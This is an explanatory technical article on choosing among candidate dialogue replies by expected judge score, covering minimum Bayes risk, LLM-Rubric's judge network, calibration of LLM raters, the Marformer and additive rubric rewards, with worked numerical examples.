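# Choosing among candidate dialogue responses by expected judge score: minimum Bayes risk selection with a predicted score distribution

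## The selection rule and its parts

Minimum Bayes risk selection by predicted judge score is a way for a dialogue system to choose its next reply. The system writes several possible replies to the same message, estimates how people would grade each one against a fixed scoring guide, and sends the reply with the highest expected grade. The principle of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss comes from statistical decision theory. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted it decades ago under the name minimum Bayes risk, or MBR. In the dialogue version, the expectation is taken over the scores that particular people would give a reply they have not read.

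When a user asks an assistant which IP addresses a cloud provider's content delivery network uses, the system samples $N$ candidate replies from a language model and shows the user only one. Ranking the candidates requires a standard for a good reply. A rubric provides one as a list of questions, called rubric items, each with a fixed set of allowed answers. The rubric in *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) has nine items for conversations of this kind. One item concerns conciseness, where 1 means every assistant turn could have been shorter and 4 means every turn had an appropriate length. Another rates overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. The people who answer the items are the judges, and their scores define the reward.

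Judges differ, even in how they use the scale. Hashemi and colleagues drew on a pool of 24 professional annotators and found that individual annotators spread their satisfaction scores over the four values in very different ways. A prediction therefore has to specify whose score it is about. A judge model takes a text, a rubric item and a judge, and returns a probability for each allowed answer; that list of probabilities is a score distribution. (In LLM-Rubric, a small neural network computes it from a language model's own answers to the rubric.)

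### Action, state and loss

Let $x$ be the dialogue so far and $c_k$ be candidate number $k$. The action is to send $c_k$. The unknown state, which affects the outcome but is hidden when the system has to act, is the full table of scores that the judges would give to all $N$ candidates. Row $k$ of this table, $s_k$, has one entry for each pair of a judge and a rubric item. A reward function $R$ turns a row into a single number, and the loss from sending $c_k$ is $-R(s_k)$.

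The Bayes risk of an action is its expected loss under the predicted distribution of the state. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marformer*, a paper on predicting missing data, illustrate the idea with a doctor who has seen a patient's symptoms but knows neither the disease nor the patient's preferences. For each treatment, the doctor averages the loss over every combination of disease and preference, weighting each combination by its probability given the symptoms. The best treatment is the one with the lowest average. For replies, the same calculation gives

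$$\text{risk}(c_k) = -\sum_{s} \hat p(s \mid x, c_k)\, R(s).$$

The sum runs over only the possible rows for $c_k$. The other candidates' scores drop out because they don't affect the reward from sending $c_k$, and the probabilities of all their possible values add up to 1. So the judge model can evaluate one candidate at a time. Without its minus sign, the sum is the expected reward of $c_k$, so the candidate with the lowest Bayes risk has the highest expected reward.

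As a procedure, the rule has four steps:

1. Sample $N$ candidates from the language model, given the dialogue so far.
2. Append each candidate to the dialogue, and use the judge model to predict a score distribution for every rubric item and every judge that the reward depends on.
3. Compute each candidate's expected reward, weighting the reward of each possible set of scores by its predicted probability.
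4. Send the candidate with the highest expected reward.

Step 3 takes little computation when the reward is a sum over items and judges, because the separate score distributions from step 2 are then enough. For other rewards, it could require going through every possible set of scores, and nine items with four answers each already allow 262,144 sets from a single judge.

The rule is optimal in expectation only for the utility and distribution it uses, as Daheim and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, which applies a closely related rule to tutoring and peer review. If the judge model mispredicts the judges' scores, or the rubric leaves out something users care about, the rule will maximize the wrong quantity. It also searches only among the $N$ candidates, so it cannot do better than the best reply in the sample.

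### A worked example

Suppose that one judge's overall satisfaction is all that matters and that the reward is simply the score. The system has sampled two candidates. A is a plain and adequate answer. B is more ambitious, and this judge will probably love it but may find it beside the point. The judge model returns these distributions:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
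| Candidate A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.3 |

For A the sum is $0.1 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 4 = 3.0$. For B it is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 4 = 3.3$. The Bayes risks are −3.0 and −3.3, so the system sends B, even though B has a one-in-five chance of receiving the lowest possible score and A has none. With the raw score as the reward, B's high probability of a 4 outweighs its smaller probability of a 1.

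Hashemi and colleagues also use the term "Bayes risk", but their action is to report a single predicted score for a text rather than to send a reply, as in selection. Their loss is the squared difference between the reported score and the judge's actual score. The mean of the score distribution minimizes the expected loss, so their system would use the same arithmetic as in the example and report 3.0 for A and 3.3 for B.

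### The proposal in LLM-Rubric

The idea of using such a judge model to select replies appears in Appendix K of the LLM-Rubric paper. The appendix is mainly about calibration, meaning the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and it lists several decisions that calibrated probabilities could support. Under "Text selection", Hashemi and colleagues suggest that a system in the middle of a conversation could draft a handful of replies and send whichever has the highest expected reward. They add a condition and a claim. The condition is that the reward is a sum with one term for every pair of a rubric item and a judge,

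$$\sum_{i,a} f_{i,a}(y_i^a),$$

and the claim is that the predicted distribution $\hat p$ then gives an unbiased expectation, whatever the functions $f_{i,a}$ are.

In this formula, $i$ runs over rubric items and $a$ over judges. The score that judge $a$ gives on item $i$ is $y_i^a$, and $f_{i,a}$ converts that score into a contribution to the reward. The worked example has one item, one judge and $f(y) = y$. A designer could instead double the weight of one item, or give credit only for scores of 3 and above. Setting $f_{i,a}$ to zero for every judge but one would tailor the replies to that person. Hashemi and colleagues say in their ethics statement that such tailoring could make users more satisfied, but could also maximize their engagement even when that harms them.

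"Unbiased" refers to averages over many cases. For the related use of reporting an expected score, the appendix uses the more cautious phrase "approximately unbiased", meaning that the expected score matches the judge's actual score on average over held-out examples. The claim about selection is stated in one sentence, without a derivation.

Hashemi and colleagues did not test this selection rule either. Their experiments measure how well the predicted scores match human scores on existing conversations. Their limitations section says that they did not evaluate harder uses "such as choosing among similar candidate answers", and that evaluating them accurately enough might require more rubric items. The proposal therefore rests on the judge model's quality and an argument about expected scores, without a trial in which a system picked replies this way and judges scored them.

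Selection by a weighted sum of predicted ratings is older than the proposal, however. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe a Google dialogue model that rated its own candidates. It first discarded those whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

and sent the top one. Each of the three labels is 0 or 1, and the expected value of a 0/1 label is the probability that it equals 1. The ranking score is therefore exactly the expected reward for a reward of three points for a sensible reply and one point each for a specific and an interesting one. The training labels came from majority votes among five crowdworkers, so the panel as a whole plays the part of a single judge. The safety filter lies outside the sum: no amount of interest could buy back a candidate that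 failed it.

Rubric rewards are still commonly weighted sums. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) defines the reward of a response as a sum of yes-or-no criteria with nonnegative weights. An LLM rater decides whether the response meets each criterion, so the reward is known and there is no human score to predict.

### MBR decoding in translation

Most of the literature on minimum Bayes risk in language generation concerns a different unknown, the reference. Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, brought the principle to translation, where quality is usually measured by closeness to a reference, which is a human translation. The system has no reference at run time, and it could not be sure of one anyway because good translators differ. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, in *High Quality Rather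 than High Model Probability*, give the example of a German sentence about an outbreak that came "mit Ansage", which one translator rendered as "predictably" and another as "on cue".

The ideal rule would average a candidate's closeness to the reference over everything a human translator might have written. Nobody knows that distribution, so Freitag and colleagues substitute the translation model's own. They sample translations $r_1, \dots, r_M$ from the model, treat each as if it were a reference, and choose

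$$\hat h = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} u(h, r_m),$$

where $u(h, r)$ is an automatic measure of how good translation $h$ is if $r$ is the reference. The samples usually serve as the candidates too, as *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) notes in its account of the standard method. Each candidate then meets every other one, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size. The 1,000 samples per sentence that Freitag and colleagues drew mean about a million comparisons. Selection by judge score involves no comparisons between candidates, and its work grows only in proportion to their number.

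Reference-based MBR favours candidates that resemble the rest of the sample, and in dialogue the typical reply may be a poor one. In an example from Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, a customer's router drops its connection every hour, and the prompt tells the model to answer with either repair steps or a draft warranty email, but not both. Some of the sampled replies were lists of steps and others were emails. Standard MBR picked a reply that mixed the two, because the mixture was fairly similar to both groups. Eikema and colleagues also built sets of replies that contained several distinct kinds. On these sets, the standard choice was the best representative of a single kind in only 36% of cases when similarity was measured with BERTScore, and 48% with BLEURT.

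The judge-score formula does not reward a candidate for resembling the others. An item on following instructions would lower the mixed reply's score, provided the judge model predicts that judges would notice the breach. A compromise can still win if judges disagree sharply about the alternatives and all find the compromise tolerable. In that case it wins on its predicted scores, the criterion the reward's designer specified.

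### Best-of-N and the common formula

Best-of-N sampling is simpler than MBR decoding. In the standard definition, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) restates, a reward model assigns one real number $r(x, c)$ to a prompt $x$ and a response $c$. The system draws $N$ responses and returns the one with the largest number. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) uses the same LLM rater, Prometheus, for both methods and shows that they differ little in implementation. For MBR decoding, Prometheus scores each candidate from 1 to 5 against the other candidates as references, while best-of-N omits the reference from Prometheus's input.

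All of these methods fit one formula:

$$\hat c = \arg\max_{c} \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, G(c, \omega),$$

where $\omega$ is the unknown state, $P$ its predicted distribution and $G(c, \omega)$ the gain from choosing $c$ when the state is $\omega$.

| Method | Unknown state $\omega$ | Gain $G(c, \omega)$ | Source of $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by judge score | Scores the judges would give | Reward computed from the scores for $c$ | Judge model |
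| MBR decoding in translation | The reference text | Closeness of $c$ to the reference | Samples from the translation model |
| Best-of-N with a single-number scorer | None | The scorer's number for $c$ | Not needed |

In the last row, the gain is the same in every state and the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum equals $r(x, c)$.

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) used this kind of rewriting in *It's MBR All the Way Down* to show that several methods with other names are special cases of MBR. One of them, range voting, is very close to selection by judge score. In range voting, every voter scores every candidate, and the candidate with the highest total or average wins. If the voters are the judges, selection by judge score amounts to range voting with predicted scores. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, describe a hybrid rule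 for mathematics problems in which each sampled solution votes for its own final answer, weighted by the score a reward model gives that solution.

The rule of Daheim and Gurevych also fits the formula. In their peer-review task, the candidates are reviews, and the unknown state is the score that the *paper* under review should get. One distribution over that score serves all the candidates, and the gain measures how good a review is and how well it agrees with a given score. In selection by judge score, by contrast, the unknown scores are grades for the candidates themselves, so each candidate needs its own prediction.

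Selection by judge score differs less from best-of-N than the table suggests. Computing an expected reward for each candidate and keeping the highest is already best-of-N, with the expected reward as the scorer. Singh and colleagues observe that the loss of an action is an unknown quantity, so a model can learn to predict it directly instead of predicting all the variables behind it. A single-number scorer that had learned the expected reward perfectly would choose the same replies as a method that calculates it explicitly.

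Predicting score distributions is useful when the reward changes, because the judge model does not need retraining. Suppose the designer in the worked example counts only scores of 3 and above as success, and sets $f(y) = 1$ for those scores and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of A is now $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$ and that of B is $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$, so the system sends A. If it had stored only the mean scores, 3.0 and 3.3, it would still send B.

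## Predicting how judges will score a reply

A judge model can use a language model to rate each candidate on a rubric. For each rubric item, the language model computes a probability for every allowed answer. A system can use these probabilities directly as the score distribution or feed them into a smaller model trained on human scores.

### Reading an LLM rater's answer probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the prompt contains a dialogue, one rubric item and an instruction to print only 1, 2, 3 or 4. Let $q(k)$ be the probability of the token for score $k$ at the point where the answer is due. Rescaling the four values so that they add up to 1 gives a score distribution:

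$$p(k) = \frac{q(k)}{q(1)+q(2)+q(3)+q(4)}.$$

If the four tokens have probabilities 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.30, the rest of the vocabulary has the remaining 0.10. Rescaling the four to sum to 1 gives about 0.06, 0.11, 0.50 and 0.33, with an expected score of 3.1.

This takes one pass through the model per rubric item, but it requires access to the probabilities. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which applies the same method to yes-or-no verdicts, examines a commercial API that returns only the 20 most probable tokens. This limit matters little on a four-point scale but would leave out most of the ratings on a scale from 1 to 100. Without probabilities, a system can sample the rating several times and count the answers. A single sample is a noisy substitute. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) compared ten sampled ratings per response from each of 12 rater models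 and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one.

Choosing between candidates by their most likely score works poorly because it creates ties. A reply with a 90% chance of a 4 and a reply with a 50% chance of a 4 may both come out as 4. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses this point to argue for the expected score instead. Ties are common in practice. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that, on a five-point scale, Llama 70B's rating was strictly higher for GPT-4's preferred reply in only 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B's was in 16.9%.

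When a system has to report one number, the best choice depends on how errors are measured. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a product review for which a model predicts one star with probability 0.3, three stars with 0.3 and five stars with 0.4. If only exact matches count, the best answer is the most likely rating, 5. For absolute error it is the median, 3, and for squared error it is the mean, 3.2. The paper's method draws samples from the model and reports whichever statistic suits the error measure. On a task of rating sentence similarity from 0 to 5, this gave lower error than taking the model's top answer, though the gains shrank as the models grew. The typical error fell from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest PaLM-2 model and from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest.

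More recently, *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that the expected score usually agreed better with human scores than the single most likely score did, in tests on several small open models. The paper also tried five scoring scales in the prompt, ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. Each scale worked best for at least one combination of dataset and model, so a scale that suits one rater may not suit another.

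A developer can also train the rater so that its expected score comes closer to the human one. This is regression-aware fine-tuning. Leaving out any reasoning that the rater writes before its score, the loss that *REAL* (2026) gives for it is

$$(\hat y - y^*)^2 - \lambda \log \pi(y^*), \qquad \hat y = \sum_k k\,\pi(k),$$

where $y^*$ is the human score, $\pi(k)$ the rater's probability for score $k$, and $\lambda$ the weight on the second term. *TRACT* (2025) combines this kind of training with written reasoning. *RELISH* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, reports good predictions even when the sum runs over only a few possible scores.

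The squared-error term is weak for reply selection because it depends only on the mean of the predicted distribution. A rater that puts all its probability on 3 has the same squared error as one that splits it evenly between 2 and 4. But if the reward counts only scores of 3 and above, the first rater's expected reward is 1 and the second's is 0.5. Only the logarithmic term penalizes a rater for putting low probability on the right score.

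### Fitting the probabilities to human scores

An LLM rater's probabilities describe its own answers, which can differ systematically from people's. *Rating the Raters* (2026) placed nine language models on a severity scale derived from human ratings of hateful comments. All nine were more likely than the median human to label comments as hateful, so averaging their ratings would not have removed the difference.

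Calibration corrects such differences by using texts that people have already scored to learn a mapping from the rater's probabilities to the frequencies of human scores. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared several ways of doing this on 14 benchmarks in which more than one person had rated each text. The rater was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted distribution and the distribution of human ratings of the same text, which is 0 when the two are identical and about 0.83 when they have no overlap. Four of the benchmarks concern dialogue: overall quality, naturalness, use of context and engagement.

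| Method | Distance, all 14 benchmarks | Distance, four dialogue benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | 0.565 | 0.499 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 | 0.432 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.377 | 0.387 |
| Human-residual steering | 0.352 | 0.372 |

Temperature scaling makes every distribution flatter or sharper by the same factor. It can correct overconfidence, but it doesn't change which score is most likely. Dirichlet calibration recombines the logarithms of the probabilities with learned weights, so it can also move probability from one score to another and correct a rater that is too lenient. Human-residual steering, which Lyu and colleagues propose, predicts a small correction to the vector that represents the text at one layer of the model, and the remaining layers turn the corrected vector into new probabilities.

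Dirichlet calibration, which needs only the rater's output, accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the total improvement across the 14 benchmarks, and on naturalness it was marginally better than steering. Fine-tuning the rater's weights on human distributions did better still, but required training about 88 times as many parameters as steering.

Other methods fit an LLM rater to human scores without producing a distribution for each text. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the rater work through a fixed checklist, marking each entry 0, 1 or 2 and quoting evidence from the text. A regression on 200 human-scored examples turns the marks into a score, and a final step adjusts the scores so that their overall histogram matches the human one. On student essays rated by GPT-4o-mini, agreement with human scores rose from 0.458 when the rater was asked directly for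 a score to 0.708 with this method, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On summaries rated by Llama 3.1 8B, however, the method reached 0.206, while a rival checklist method reached 0.259.

The selection rule uses the probability that a particular reply will receive each score, such as a 2 or a 4. A matching histogram shows only that the rater gives these scores about as often overall as people do.

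Lyu and colleagues predict a distribution for each text, but it covers the whole pool of annotators. If 30% of the pool would give a reply a 2, the predicted probability of a 2 should be 0.3, regardless of which annotators they are. These distributions are enough to compute a reward that weights all judges equally, but not one that gives some judges more weight.

### The LLM-Rubric network

LLM-Rubric makes separate predictions for each judge. Hashemi and colleagues prompt an LLM rater, in their case GPT-3.5, with each of the nine rubric items separately so that one answer cannot influence the next. The probabilities of all the allowed answers form a vector $x$ of roughly three dozen numbers. The method doesn't rescale each item's probabilities to sum to 1, so if the rater puts much of its probability on something other than an allowed answer, the next stage can use the low total as a sign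 that the item is unreliable.

The next stage is a small neural network with two hidden layers and an output layer:

$$z_1 = \sigma\big((W_1 + W_1^a)[1; x]\big), \qquad z_2 = \sigma\big((W_2 + W_2^a)[1; z_1]\big),$$

$$\hat p_a(\cdot \mid \text{item } i) = \text{softmax}\big((V_i + V_i^a)[1; z_2]\big).$$

The notation $[1; x]$ means the vector $x$ with a 1 placed in front, which gives each layer a constant term. The function $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinearity, and softmax turns the final numbers into probabilities. The matrices $W_1$, $W_2$ and $V_i$ are the same for all judges. The matrices with the superscript $a$ hold adjustments for judge $a$, which let the network represent a judge who rarely gives a 4 or cares unusually strongly about conciseness. Only the output layer has separate weights for each rubric item.

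Because the whole vector $x$ enters the first layer, a prediction about one item can use the rater's answers to all nine. When Hashemi and colleagues removed the item about how many claims carry a citation, the correlation between predicted and actual overall satisfaction on real dialogues dropped from 0.350 to 0.075. Removing the satisfaction question itself only reduced it to 0.287.

They train the network by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that maximize

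$$\sum \log \hat p_a(y_i^a),$$

where $y_i^a$ is the score that judge $a$ actually gave on item $i$, and the sum runs over all human scores in the training data. A prediction that gave the actual score a probability of 0.7 contributes −0.36, and one that gave it 0.1 contributes −2.30. If 30% of apparently identical cases receive a 2, the best prediction for all of them assigns a probability of 0.3 to a 2. The objective therefore rewards honest probabilities as well as correct guesses.

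During pre-training, the network learns from the scores on all nine items, which helps it find features that are useful for any of them. Fine-tuning then uses only the scores for overall satisfaction. Removing either phase lowered the correlation on real dialogues, to 0.226 without pre-training and 0.249 without fine-tuning. To predict another item, Hashemi and colleagues fine-tune the network again on that item. A reward that uses all nine items would therefore need either nine fine-tuned versions or the less accurate pre-trained network.

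Hashemi and colleagues give several reasons for having the network predict a full distribution of each judge's scores instead of only the mean. Learning to predict every probability makes fuller use of the training data, and in pilot experiments it was slightly more accurate than predicting the mean. A distribution also shows how uncertain the prediction is, and its mean always lies between 1 and 4. On held-out synthetic dialogues, the predicted probabilities for satisfaction were close to the observed frequencies.

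### Accuracy on real dialogues

For training data, Hashemi and colleagues took 50 topics from search queries about Microsoft's Azure cloud service and had each of five dialogue systems generate a simulated conversation on every topic. Three judges from the pool of 24 scored each of the 250 conversations. Quality checks left 741 completed questionnaires, about 31 per judge. For the test data, 13 of the same judges held 223 real conversations with three of the systems and scored them afterwards.

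The table shows how well different methods predicted overall satisfaction in these real conversations. The error is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual scores, in points on the four-point scale.

| Method | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every conversation | 0.82 | – |
| LLM rater's most likely score | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| LLM rater's expected score | 0.901 | 0.143 |
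| Network using only the satisfaction question | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| Full LLM-Rubric network | 0.422 | 0.350 |
| Full network without judge-specific weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| Network that also receives the judge's own answers to the other eight items | 0.289 | 0.717 |

The raw expected score was less accurate than a constant guess. Calibrating the satisfaction question for each judge barely improved on the constant, and most of the gain came from adding the other eight questions. Personalization mattered more than any other design choice that Hashemi and colleagues tested, and removing it raised the error by more than 40% and reduced the correlation by almost half.

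The error and correlation reported for the full network are hard to reconcile. Predictions that have a correlation $r$ with the actual scores leave at least a fraction $1 - r^2$ of the scores' variance unexplained. The real satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of about 0.8, so a correlation of 0.350 implies an error of at least 0.75. The reported error of 0.422 would require a much higher correlation if both figures describe the same 223 scores.

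The correlation matters more than the error for selection, because choosing a reply requires ranking the candidates. A model can reduce its error by learning that one judge is generous, but that raises the predictions for all of that judge's candidates equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. The correlation may still overstate how well the model ranks replies, because it compares whole conversations on different topics, which probably differ more than several replies to the same message.

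These accuracy figures are dated, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The last row of the table suggests that the judge was the main obstacle to accurate prediction. When the network received the judge's own answers to the other eight items, the correlation doubled to 0.717. More data of the same kind would probably have helped less, because accuracy had almost levelled off after 80% of the training set.

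### The Marformer

LLM-Rubric's network always takes the same input, the LLM rater's answers about one text. The Marformer, which Singh and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that predicts any missing rating from whatever ratings are present, human or machine. For example, if one judge has already scored a text, the Marformer can use that score to predict another judge's.

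The method treats the data as a three-way table with one cell for each combination of text, judge and rubric item, and counts the LLM rater as one of the judges. Each cell holds a vector with a marker showing whether the rating is missing and four numbers that softmax turns into a score distribution. For a known human rating of 3, the third number starts at 20 and the others at 0, which puts nearly all the probability on 3. For a missing rating, all four start at 0, so each score begins with a probability of one quarter. The LLM rater's cells contain its full distribution over the four scores.

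Eight layers then update the vectors. In each layer, a cell collects information from other cells through attention, which is a weighted average with learned weights. Ordinary attention sets the weight by comparing a query vector $q_i$ from the receiving cell with a key vector $k_j$ from the other cell. Relational attention adds information about how the two cells are connected:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top \big(k_j + \sum_{\rho} a_\rho\big)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

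Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the sum runs over the relations $\rho$ that hold between the cells, which can share a text, a judge or a rubric item. Each relation has a learned vector $a_\rho$, and a softmax over all the scores $e_{ij}$ gives the weights. The model can thus learn to use a judge's rating of a text for conciseness to help predict the same judge's satisfaction with it. Similar learned vectors add relation-specific information to the weighted average.

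Each text, judge and rubric item also has its own vector, in which the model can combine evidence from all the related ratings, such as evidence that a judge is strict. A new reply has no history, so the model must build its vector from the ratings attached to it. To prepare the model for this, training on the LLM-Rubric data leaves out what it has learned about individual texts 70% of the time.

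Singh and colleagues train the Marformer by masking, much as some language models learn by filling in hidden words. They repeatedly hide a random 15% of the known ratings and train the model to give the hidden scores a high probability, based on the visible ratings. A small additional term in the loss trains it to reproduce the visible ratings. The loss excludes ratings that nobody collected, which is sound only under assumptions about why they are missing.

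Singh and colleagues used 225 conversations from the LLM-Rubric data, with GPT-4o-mini as the LLM rater, and set aside 25 for testing. For those 25, the model received the LLM's distributions but no human scores, which is the same kind of information a system has when it selects a reply. It then had to predict all 666 scores that the human judges had given.

With 175 training conversations, the Marformer had a log-loss of 1.007, against 1.093 for a Bayesian model that treats each judge as a blend of a few typical judges. Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual score, so lower is better. The Marformer's squared error was also lower, at 0.59 against 0.78, and it trained in about 22 minutes instead of 162. The baselines didn't include LLM-Rubric's network, so the test doesn't show whether that network or the Marformer predicts better.

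The Marformer predicts poorly when it has little training data. With only 10 training conversations, it had a log-loss of 1.95, far worse than the 1.386 that comes from giving each of the four scores a probability of one quarter. The Bayesian model had a log-loss of 1.39 with the same data. By 50 conversations, the Marformer was ahead, with 1.12 against the Bayesian model's 1.20.

A much simpler baseline ignores the text and predicts from how often each judge has given each score on each rubric item. Its log-loss was 1.112, which corresponds to a typical probability of 33% for the actual score, compared with 37% for the Marformer with 175 conversations. The baseline would be useless for selection because it predicts the same scores for every candidate. Much of a judge model's average accuracy can therefore come from knowledge about the judges, which doesn't help distinguish one reply from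 another.

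## Rewards that add up over rubric items

A judge model such as LLM-Rubric's network or the Marformer predicts a separate distribution for each judge's score on each rubric item. It doesn't predict joint probabilities, such as the probability that a judge will score the same reply 4 for conciseness and 2 for satisfaction. Computing an expected reward generally requires these joint probabilities, but the separate distributions are enough when the reward is a sum of terms that each use a single score.

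### Why separate predictions are enough

As before, let $s$ be a possible set of scores for one candidate, with one entry $y_i^a$ for each rubric item $i$ and judge $a$. The expected reward is

$$E[R] = \sum_s \hat p(s) \sum_{i,a} f_{i,a}(y_i^a).$$

Both sums are finite, so their order doesn't matter. Moving the sum over items and judges to the front leaves one average for each pair of an item and a judge:

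$$E[R] = \sum_{i,a} \sum_s \hat p(s)\, f_{i,a}(y_i^a).$$

The function $f_{i,a}$ looks at only one entry of $s$. Every set in which that entry is $k$ contributes the same value, $f_{i,a}(k)$, and the probabilities of all these sets add up to the probability that judge $a$ gives a $k$ on item $i$. Writing this probability as $\hat p_{i,a}(k)$ gives

$$E[R] = \sum_{i,a} \sum_k \hat p_{i,a}(k)\, f_{i,a}(k).$$

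The probabilities $\hat p_{i,a}(k)$ form the marginal distribution of a single score, which is what the judge model predicts.

None of these steps requires the scores to be independent. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give a reply a 2 or a 4 for conciseness, and the same for satisfaction, and the reward is the sum of the two scores. If the scores always match, the total is 4 half the time and 8 the other half. If one score is always 2 when the other is 4, the total is always 6. If the scores are independent, the total is 4, 6 or 8 with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The average is 6 in all three cases, because dependence between the scores changes how much the total varies but not its mean.

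This is convenient because the scores probably depend on one another. Hashemi and colleagues train their network as if the scores for a text were independent once the text is known, but they acknowledge that a judge's mood, for example, could affect several answers at once. A system would have to model these dependencies to put error bars on the total reward. It can ignore them when computing the expected reward, though it still needs each score's marginal distribution to be right.

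With $I$ items, $J$ judges and $K$ score levels, the final formula has $I \times J \times K$ products per candidate. Nine items, 24 judges and four levels give 864 products, whereas going through every possible set of scores would mean $4^{216}$ sets, or about $10^{130}$. The formula takes far less computation than the predictions. In LLM-Rubric, the LLM rater has to answer nine questions about each candidate, but the small network uses the same answers for every judge, so another judge only adds a pass through that network.

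### What each score is worth

The derivation also works for any function $f_{i,a}$, including one that isn't linear or doesn't increase with the score. One LLM-Rubric item asks whether the number of exchanges between user and assistant was appropriate. A 1 means that fewer would have been better, a 2 that more were needed, and a 3 that the number was reasonable. Hashemi and colleagues concede that these scores are out of order, since a 3 should be closer to a 1 than to a 2. Multiplying the score by a positive weight would reward a 2 more than a 1, but a designer could instead set $f(1) = 0.5$, $f(2) = 0$ and $f(3) = 1$.

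Four other items in the same rubric concern references and don't apply to a conversation without any. If some candidates come with references and others don't, the designer also has to decide what an inapplicable item contributes to the total. Leaving it out of a sum of raw scores would disadvantage candidates without references, because even the worst score on an item adds a point.

In an additive reward, the designer can also choose $f$ to set how much each step on a scale from 1 to 4 counts. This answers a common objection to averaging answers on such a scale. The answers are ordered, but the step from 1 to 2 may not matter as much as the step from 3 to 4. The raw mean treats all steps as equal, which Hashemi and colleagues note is not always appropriate.

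Candidates A and B from the first section show how much this can matter. With the raw score as the reward, B beat A by 3.3 to 3.0 despite its one-in-five chance of a 1. Suppose the designer regards a 1 as a serious failure and counts it as −3, leaving the other scores unchanged. The comparison now also includes a new candidate, C.

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
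| Value $f$ | −3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Candidate A | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Candidate B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Candidate C | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

For B, the sum is now $0.2 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times 3 + 0.7 \times 4 = 2.5$. A has no chance of scoring 1, so its sum stays at 3.0 and the system now chooses A over B. The choice switches from B to A once a score of 1 counts for less than −0.5.

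B and C have the same mean score, so a system that had stored only the means would treat them as equal, whatever value the designer later assigned to a score of 1. When the full distributions are used, they differ by 0.8 points.

A designer can choose values like −3 by thinking about gambles. With raw scores, a gamble between a 4 and a 1 has a higher expected reward than a certain 3 if the chance of the 4 is above two-thirds. If a 1 counts as −3, that chance has to be above six-sevenths, or about 86%. A value near −3 therefore suits a designer who would want roughly that much confidence before taking the risk.

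Some evidence suggests that penalising possible low scores also helps predict which replies people prefer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had LLM raters score pairs of responses on a nine-point scale, then compared ways of using the scores to pick the response that humans had preferred. One method subtracts from each mean the lower semi-deviation, a measure of how far scores tend to fall below the mean. On the RewardBench test set, this raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose by 0.2 points for GPT-4o and fell by 0.1 points for Llama. The effect is too small to guide the choice of $f$, and the method is not an expected reward for any $f$, because the semi-deviation is the square root of an average. In the example, the method would give A about 2.7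 and B about 2.3, so it would also favour A.

### When a sum is the right reward

The expected value of an additive reward depends only on the marginal distribution of each rubric item. Conversely, if someone's preferences between gambles depend only on the marginals, a sum can represent those preferences. This condition is called additive independence in utility theory. Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) defined it using pairs of gambles between which a person is indifferent, and showed that it leads to an additive utility function. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) states that gambles with the same marginal distribution for each attribute are always equally good if and only if the utility is a sum of functions of the separate attributes.

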